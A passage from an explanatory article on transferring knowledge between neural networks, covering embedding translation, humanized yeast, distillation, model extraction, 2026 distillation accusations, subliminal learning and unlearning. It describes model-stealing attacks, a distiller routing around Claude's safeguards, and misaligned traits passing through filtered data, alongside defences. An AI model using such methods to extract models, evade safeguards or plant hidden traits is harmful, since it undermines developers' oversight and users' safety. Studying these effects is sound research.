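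They used a million passages for one model and a million different ones for the other. Their program, vec2vec, converts embeddings from either model into a shared form and then into the other model's form. It can't check whether a translation is right, so its training imposes other conditions:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
- Translating an embedding into the other form and back should return the original.
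- Texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Moving parts of one model into another can work if both models arrange texts in roughly the same overall shape, because one shape will then fit over the other in only a few ways.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by finding the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, the closest embedding was the correct match 82 to 100% of the time. Standard matching methods found almost no correct matches, even when both sets of embeddings came from the same texts. For three models built on BERT, the original embeddings matched 99 to 100% of the time without translation, probably because the models had inherited a common arrangement from BERT.

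The method has clear limits. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60%. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, ranged from almost 0 to 72%. In one pair of models, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the data for one side was cut to 50,000 embeddings, and to 1% when it was cut to 10,000.

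Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for a pair of unrelated models, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but someone without matched examples from both models might have trouble telling which run had worked.

They present the results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The results are good evidence that text models arrange everyday English in similar ways, but the failures on medical records and CLIP count against a universal arrangement. Translation could also help someone who steals a database of embeddings learn about the original texts. For some pairs of models, an AI judge found that text reconstructed from translated embeddings revealed some information from 80% of the emails in a sample.

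### Human genes in yeast

Humans and baker's yeast last had a common ancestor about a billion years ago, but they still share thousands of genes. In 2015 biologists reported testing whether the human versions of 414 genes that yeast needs to live could replace the yeast versions. They gave yeast each human gene, disabled the yeast version, and checked whether the cells grew. The human gene worked in 176 cases, or 43%. Including earlier published results raised the figure to 47%.

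The similarity between the human and yeast genes' sequences predicted success poorly, except when it was very high or very low. The group of genes that a gene works with was a better predictor. Of the 19 human genes tested that help make sterols, a group of fats that includes cholesterol, 17 worked in yeast. None of the 13 tested from three large protein complexes did, including two complexes that help start DNA replication. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* (Kachroo, Vandeloo et al., 2022), a review from the group that did the tests, attributes this pattern to whether a human protein can interact with yeast proteins as the original did. A human gene may therefore fail in yeast even if its function hasn't changed.

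The proteasome, a barrel-shaped complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, is an example. Of 28 human parts tested in yeast, 21 worked, and the failures were in two groups of parts that touch each other. One part failed because it didn't fit, and changing a single amino acid made it work. The changed part worked even after the researchers disabled its ability to cut proteins, so yeast could manage without that ability.

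Replacing a part's neighbours can also help. In *Stepwise Humanization of the Yeast TRAPP Core Enables Functional Analysis*, Abboud, Shokohi and colleagues (2026) replaced yeast parts of TRAPP, a complex that helps move material around the cell, with human ones. Three human parts had failed when tested alone. When the researchers replaced neighbouring yeast parts as well, parts that had failed could work, although one still didn't. Other researchers have replaced the whole set of yeast enzymes that break down glucose with human ones, but some of the enzymes needed further mutations to work well, which is another example of epistasis.

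Sometimes only one section of a protein is incompatible. *Genetic dissection of human ABCE1 in yeast reveals separable requirements* describes a protein with five sections, four of which are interchangeable between humans and yeast. The human protein fails in yeast because of the fifth, but works if that section comes from yeast. Other incompatibilities are more widespread. In *Humanization reveals pervasive incompatibility of yeast and human kinetochore components*, Ólafsson, Haase and Boeke (2023) studied the structures that separate chromosomes when a cell divides. Humans and yeast share most of the parts of these structures, but their sequences have diverged considerably.

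### Shared ancestry and standard interfaces

Shared ancestry helps because both systems inherit the same conventions, such as which unit does which job or which surfaces of two proteins fit together. But systems can lose these conventions at very different rates. The Japanese and biomedical models became incompatible within two billion tokens of training each, whereas many human and yeast proteins are still interchangeable after a billion years of separate evolution.

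The 2015 yeast study included a simulation that suggests a reason. The researchers simulated the evolution of two proteins that bind to each other. When selection required the two to keep binding, each could often still bind the other's ancestral form, even after its own sequence had changed greatly. When selection required only that the proteins remain stable, they quickly lost this ability. Ordinary fine-tuning resembles the second case, because the loss rewards performance on the new task and doesn't penalise incompatibility with related models.

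A standard interface can make shared ancestry less important. The enzymes that make sterols pass small molecules to one another, and most of those molecules are the same in yeast and humans. This may be why so many of the enzymes can be swapped between the two species, while proteins that must fit tightly against each other often can't. The hidden layers of neural networks have no standard interface like a chip's instruction set, so engineers have to start from a common base model, match units between the networks or train a translator between them.

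Language models all read and write text, and this shared interface lets one model learn from another's answers even if their internal parts are incompatible.

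## Training a student on a teacher's outputs

Distillation trains a student network on a teacher's outputs. It works even if the two networks differ in size and design, and it doesn't require matching up their units or seeing the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

### Softened probabilities

A network that classifies images calculates a score z for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues used this formula:

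qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all classes j

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a cat and gives scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for car:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

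Every photograph of a cat has the same correct label, "cat". The teacher's output also includes probabilities for the other classes, so a cat that looks a lot like a dog gets a much higher probability for "dog" than for "car". From these probabilities across thousands of images, the student learns which classes the teacher treats as similar, and so how the teacher tends to generalise.

The same comparisons are present at temperature 1, but a probability of 0.002 is too small to have much effect on training. Raising the temperature fixes this. Training goes as follows:

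1. The teacher processes each example at a high temperature, which gives the soft targets p.
2. The student processes the same example at the same temperature, which gives q.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss below.
4. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

L = α · H(correct label, student at temperature 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p, q)

The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is lowest when q equals p. The weight α is usually small and can be zero if the correct labels are unknown. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the two parts in balance when the temperature changes.

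That factor makes the slope of the second part with respect to any one of the student's scores T(qᵢ − pᵢ), leaving out α. Say the student agrees with the teacher about cat and dog but gives car a score of −4 instead of −1. At temperature 1, it assigns car a probability of 0.0001 when the target is 0.002, so the slope is about −0.002. At temperature 4, it assigns 0.06 when the target is 0.12, so the slope is −0.24, more than 100 times as steep.

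Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74.

They also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could still learn something about 3s from the teacher's probabilities, which reflected how much each 2 or 8 resembled a 3. It recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its mistakes came from a single constant that made it answer "3" too rarely, and correcting that constant raised the total to 996. This slightly overstates the student's performance, because the researchers chose the size of the correction using the test images.

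### Similar scores, different answers

These experiments measured accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues also measured fidelity, mainly by how often the student chose the same class as the teacher.

In one easy case, a student copied its teacher almost perfectly. The teacher, a small digit-reading network, was trained on only 200 images, so it got about 15% of test images wrong. The student had the same design and learned from the teacher's answers on a very large set of images. It agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes too.

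Larger networks were much harder to copy. A ResNet-56 student trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object agreed with a teacher of the same design on less than 80% of test images. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many methods for varying the training images.

Even that figure overstates how much the student had copied. A network that is right 75% of the time and another that is right 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of images, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, which means that much of the agreement came from both networks being right.

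A student with the same design as its teacher could match it perfectly if it had the same weights, so the student's size can't be the main reason for the mismatch. The students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they had trained on, so a shortage of examples wasn't the main problem either. In one experiment, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raised agreement on those images only from 79% to 83%.

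Stanton and colleagues then started students at various points on a straight line from random weights to the teacher's. Students that started up to a quarter of the way along ended in a separate basin and disagreed with the teacher substantially. A student that started three-eighths of the way along ended in the teacher's basin and agreed with it almost completely. Gradient descent could therefore produce a near-perfect copy, but only for someone who already had the teacher's weights and so didn't need to distil it.

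Disagreeing with the teacher sometimes helps a student. A student with the same design as its teacher can become more accurate than the teacher, which would be impossible if it copied every mistake. A closer match usually helps when the teacher is much better than the student could become alone. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when both networks have the same design, there is a strong link between how closely the student matches the teacher and how much it gains from distillation. But *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link in language models, and students that agreed more with the teacher did worse on two sets of arithmetic problems.

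Low fidelity is a problem for a company that has spent months testing the teacher for dangerous mistakes, because a student that disagrees with the teacher on 14% of ordinary images needs its own testing.

### Learning from text the teacher wrote

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, so a student can learn from softened probabilities at every position in a text. But the trainer needs access to the teacher's scores, and the two models normally need the same list of tokens. The other way requires only the teacher's writing. The trainer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest, minimising

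L = −Σ log p(token t, given the prompt and all earlier tokens)

where p is the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote. Each token is a bare label again, like "cat", so one answer contains less information than the full probabilities. Many answers make up for some of this. If the teacher continues a sentence with "large" 70% of the time and "big" 30% of the time, a thousand samples will show roughly that ratio. The trainer can also target particular skills by choosing the prompts, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

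The best-known success came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of which contained reasoning. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a hard contest for American school pupils, and on MATH-500, a broader set.

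| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and the model in the fifth row. Both started from the same kind of base, but the fifth-row model was trained instead by attempting problems and receiving rewards for correct answers. Training on the larger model's solutions worked much better.

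### Style or ability

Two years earlier, many researchers had concluded that this kind of imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators had hardly improved, except on tasks the training answers covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues recommended building better base models instead of imitating.

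The DeepSeek students clearly learned more than style, since style alone doesn't solve contest problems. Part of the difference is in the training text, which contained checked, worked solutions, whereas a typical chatbot answer leaves out most of the work. The base models were also much stronger. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The number of AIME 2024 problems it solved, out of 30, rose from 8 to 15. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that was new to the model, so they probably taught it to make better use of what it already knew. This fits the 2023 advice about base models, but not the conclusion that imitation was a false promise.

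Gudibande and colleagues had also found that improvements stayed close to the tasks in the training text, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the training text contains little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student acquiring general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly everything. It gives no scores for this effect, so its size is hard to judge.

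The most capable models of 2026 that may have been trained partly by distillation come from Chinese companies that deny it or haven't confirmed it. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 reached world-class results on several benchmarks. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. These models also had extensive training of their own, so we can't tell from their scores how much of their ability came from a teacher.

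### When a teacher saves computing power

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple worked out when distillation is cheaper than ordinary training. They trained many students and teachers of different sizes, using the teachers' full probabilities, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. They estimate the computing cost as

cost ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T

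F(N) is the number of operations a model with N weights needs to process one token. The student has N_S weights and trains on D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T weights and trained on D_T tokens. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is the compute for running the teacher on the student's training text, and the third is the compute for training the teacher.

Suppose a student with 1 billion weights trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion weights and trained on 200 billion. The computing a model needs per token is roughly proportional to its number of weights. Running the teacher therefore takes about 3.3 times as much computing as training the student, and training the teacher takes 20 times as much. That extra computing is usually wasted if the teacher is built for only one student, and Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training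 is generally better in that case. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation works better up to a certain amount of computing, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's loss can rise again when the teacher becomes too strong for it to imitate well.

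For a company that imitates a competitor's model, the competitor has already paid the last and largest part of the bill.

### The same answers by another method

Even if a student matched its teacher's outputs perfectly, it might work differently. The networks that add on a clock face can get the same sums by adding angles or by taking midpoints, and the network trained to reproduce the Picbreeder skull had a very different internal organisation from the original network's. Distillation only rewards matching outputs, so the student can learn any method that its design and training make easy to find.

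A student can also have activations more like its teacher's without matching the teacher's answers more often. Stanton and colleagues trained some students from the same random initial weights as their teacher. These students' activations ended up slightly more like the teacher's than other students' did, but both groups agreed with the teacher's answers about 77% of the time.

A teacher's full output probabilities may carry some trace of its method. For example, a network that adds two numbers by taking the midpoint of their positions on a circle gives lower scores when the numbers are far apart. A student trained to match its probabilities would have to reproduce those lower scores, though it might do so by another method. Training on the final answers alone would not require this.

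Training the student on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers may not solve this problem, because the steps a model writes down may not be the ones it uses. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked it how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A student trained on that explanation might learn to carry the one instead of learning the method its teacher used.

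### What queries can reveal about weights

A company that sells access to a model through a public interface keeps the weights private, but the answers depend on the weights and therefore reveal something about them. Take a single unit that computes

y = v · ReLU(wx + b)

Suppose the teacher is a single unit that computes y = v·max(0, wx + b). If w is positive, the output is zero until x reaches −b/w, then changes with slope vw. Anyone who can choose x and see y exactly can find −b/w and vw, but not v, w and b separately. For example, the settings v = 1, w = 2, b = −6 and v = 2, w = 1, b = −3 give the same output for every input, so a student with either setting is an exact copy.

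A network of such units has many of these bends. In principle, an outsider can locate them and work backwards to the weights, apart from differences such as this one and the order of the units. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a digit-reading network with 100,000 weights almost exactly, using about 3 million queries.

Outsiders can also recover parts of much larger models. A language model's last layer turns a list of, say, 4,096 activations into scores for 100,000 tokens. At most 4,096 of these lists of scores can be linearly independent, so an outsider who collects enough of them can find the model's width by counting the independent ones. The outsider can also use the lists to calculate the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear mixing of the activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024),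 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Nobody is known to have recovered a whole leading model this way. Recovering the digit network took about 30 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would take 3 trillion queries. The method also needs exact numbers, and a chatbot normally returns only words. Imitation needs far fewer queries because the student's weights can differ from the teacher's as long as its answers are good enough. The student also usually starts from a base model that can already use a language and reproduce many facts. The *s1* model improved greatly after training on 1,000 worked solutions.

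### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, and said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

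In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies and giving much higher figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
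| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a company to collect such records by reselling access to American models. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

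Not every exchange was a training example. Alibaba used some of its exchanges to develop its own training systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to produce its distilled models in 2025, so even a small share of these totals could be enough to train a student.

The dispute became political after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no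 evidence for the claims, some of whom credited the model's technical innovations. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf in the summer. According to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the spokesperson said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many US companies have distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after the American ones to depend on them.

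The timing argument is weak, since a company could have distilled earlier American models, and fine-tuning on collected answers can be quick. The charge of a double standard is stronger when applied to distillation in general, which both sides agree is common. But it doesn't rebut the specific complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service.

The accusers have stronger evidence of who sent the requests than of what the requests achieved. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. Outsiders can't easily check those records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns when arguing for chip export controls. US agencies made a similar accusation against six companies on 8 September, which gives the claims some support from outside the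 industry. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how widespread distillation is in Chinese AI. Measuring how much distillation contributed to one model would require retraining that model without the collected text, which only the accused companies could do.

### Making imitation harder

A single request from someone copying a model looks much like any other customer's, so the main defence is to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt that all target the same skill. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect these patterns, shares what it learns with other companies and cloud providers, and asks users it suspects to prove their identity.

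It has also made the outputs less useful as training text. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which removes much of what made the DeepSeek-R1 samples valuable, but honest customers also see less of the reasoning.

No provider can take this very far, because answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful for training a student. Protecting particular abilities may be more practical. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

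## Traits that pass to a student unintended, and abilities that do not pass

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. A company that distils a model may therefore pass on traits it didn't intend to, even if it chooses prompts for the skills it wants and throws away bad answers.

### Owls in lists of numbers

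The teacher was a language model instructed to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and it gave answers such as "285, 574, 384". A program discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict format, leaving only numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

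Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with cats and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The student chose cats 91.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the control student and 3.1% for the original model.

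Traits also passed through code and written reasoning about maths problems, and some of these traits were harmful. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher trained on insecure code. Students trained on its number sequences gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on its maths reasoning also became misaligned, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

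The traits do not seem to pass through meaningful content that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the trait. None of these checks reliably revealed the traits. The best evidence came from changing the student. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. If the numbers had a hidden meaning related to owls, other capable models should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because both were developed from the same partly trained model.

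Not every trait passes. In a discussion of the work, Cloud and colleagues say they couldn't transmit wealth-seeking behaviour, and they doubt that a long password would pass.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified case, in which teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small step of gradient descent. The teacher's step reduces some loss L, such as its error on text praising owls, and changes its weights by d = −ε∇L. Now take any unrelated input, and let J be the table of slopes showing how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on that input differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

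s = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so no input can move the student away from the teacher's change. The student's loss on the owl text therefore falls or stays the same.

For example, suppose the teacher's two weights change by (0.3, 0.1), and the slopes of the single output on the unrelated input are (1, −1). The output rises by 0.2. With η = 1, the student's weights change by (0.2, −0.2). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap is still positive, at 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. If the student had started from other weights, its slopes would be different, and most of the gap between the two models' outputs would have nothing to do with owls, so the overlap could be negative.

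One reader objected that the theorem allows an overlap of zero and so doesn't predict the owl result. Cloud and colleagues agreed that they wouldn't have predicted it from the theorem alone, but replied that ruling out half the possible outcomes is still informative. The theorem also assumes that the student sees the teacher's full, unfiltered output scores, whereas the owl students took many training steps and saw only sampled, filtered numbers. So the theorem makes the effect less mysterious but doesn't prove that it must occur in language models.

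### Learning digits from noise

A small digit-reading network shows the same effect. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to read digits in the usual way. Nobody trains its extra outputs, but they change anyway because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student then sees only random noise and learns to match only the extra outputs. Li and colleagues repeated this experiment with several controls:

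| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same start, training only the shared layers | 73.11% |
| Same start, training only the weights of the extra outputs | 8.37% |

The successful student was trained without digit images or labels, and the weights leading to its digit outputs still have their random starting values. Its earlier layers changed in a way that makes those weights useful. Noise worked better than real images of digits, and Li and colleagues attribute this to noise exercising more of the network.

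The effect has limits even here. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that the student gets worse again if the teacher moves too far from the shared start. A trait also passes only if it affects the outputs that the student copies. Zhang and Chen taught teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' answers about digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, while students with a simpler, narrow design made the mistake about 41% as often as their teachers.

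### What carries the signal in language models

An early explanation was that particular tokens carry the trait. Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087" (summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues later traced the signal to the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly stopped the transfer. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroys the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so the frequency of a few favourite numbers can't fully explain the transfer.

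*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how a trait passes to a student unintended. Instructing a model to love owls has much the same effect as steering it along a fixed direction. That direction makes the model talk about owls, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as small changes in the numbers it picks. Filtering the training data removes the talk of owls and leaves the side effects. A student that starts with the same weights can reproduce these side effects by learning the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the direction for owls has different side effects, so training on the numbers doesn't teach the student that direction.

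When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they steered a model with the direction, without any instruction, its numbers did transmit the trait. Steering also helps predict which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, those that steering could make a model's favourite were generally the ones that students acquired, with a correlation of 0.75. Undoing the change along this direction in the student removed only somewhat more than half of the effect, so the direction does not fully explain it.

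A student often picks up the topic of a teacher's preference but not the attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher instructed to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, however. Students named it as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

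*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect in open models is fragile. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing each table of weights W and learning a correction, BA, the product of two thin tables. The thickness of these tables, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the standard instruction from its training, which begins "You are Qwen". Without that instruction the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Most of the effect came from early layers processing the word "Qwen".

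Calling the whole phenomenon an artifact of LoRA seems too strong, since the digit networks don't use LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA.

### Reducing the transfer

The simplest defence is to stop the student from drifting too far from its base model early in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

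loss = error on the teacher's text + λ · KL(base model, student)

They keep λ at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then lower it steadily to zero. Across five models trained on maths reasoning, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.85 percentage points, compared with 3.32 without the penalty. Maths accuracy rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, although one model lost 7.3 points of its gain. Penalties applied late in training worked less well.

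In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify the hidden trait. They have one teacher write several kinds of data and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait should change the weights by a similar amount in every copy, while the change from a useful skill should vary with the task. Suppose the trait accounts for changes of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 in four copies, and a maths skill accounts for 10, 10, 2 and 2. The average is 6 for the skill and only 1 for the trait, but dividing each average by the variance across copies gives 0.375 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

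Exaggerating the resulting direction made models mention the teacher's animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with little effect on task performance. But the method always returns some direction, so a person still has to work out whether it represents a trait. Egan and colleagues say earlier defences require knowing the trait, but the penalty on early drift doesn't.

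### Attitudes that cross between model families

Ordinary text can carry traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) trained students on text paraphrased by a teacher that preferred a particular animal, keeping only faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference also rose when the text contradicted it.

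In November 2025 researchers at LASR Labs reported in *Subliminal learning across models* that traits can pass between unrelated models. They had Gemma 3 12B give short answers to everyday questions while hinting at affection for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. About a hundred keyword filters per target removed most references. GPT-5-mini, which was told the target and how the hints worked, then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer it flagged even once. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still became more likely to name the target as a favourite, and the effect was not clearly weaker than in Gemma itself. Control students trained on clean data showed no such increase. Some students came to prefer something close to the target instead, such as Lenin over Stalin or Eastern Orthodoxy over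 Catholicism.

This condition differs from the one with meaningless numbers, and the researchers accept that it isn't strictly subliminal. The New York answers repeatedly recommended public transport, and the Stalin answers were full of "forging ahead". These associations exist in the world, so any model that has learned them can be influenced by them, whereas the link between owls and particular numbers exists only inside one family of weights. One of the researchers argued that the mechanism could still be the same, with many tiny influences adding up.

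The difference matters for detection because a capable reader may notice associations that exist in the world. Claude Opus 4.5 identified three of the five targets when a commenter gave it the datasets and explained the method. In the researchers' earlier test of those three datasets, Claude was warned only that the data might be poisoned, and it identified one.

### An ability that distillation leaves behind

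Distillation can also fail to pass on something the teacher still has. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard methods, such as training it to be as uncertain as possible about Korean text. To test how much Korean remained, they fine-tuned the model on Korean for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the best result at each point. A model that had lost the language should need about as long to learn it as one that had never seen it.

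The suppressed model relearned Korean quickly. The researchers then distilled it into a student with the same design and random starting weights. The student kept the English but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without any Korean. They got similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. Distillation helped less when the suppression method had damaged the skills the researchers wanted to keep.

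Another experiment shows that a model's outputs alone don't determine which abilities remain in it. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match a model that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, but a student with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, did not. Starting weights seem to explain both this result and the owl result. The bilingual model already had Korean in its weights, and the owl students had weights that could turn odd patterns in numbers into a preference. A student with random weights has neither, although Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it would resist hidden traits.

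Starting again from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model only partly before distilling into it:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβN

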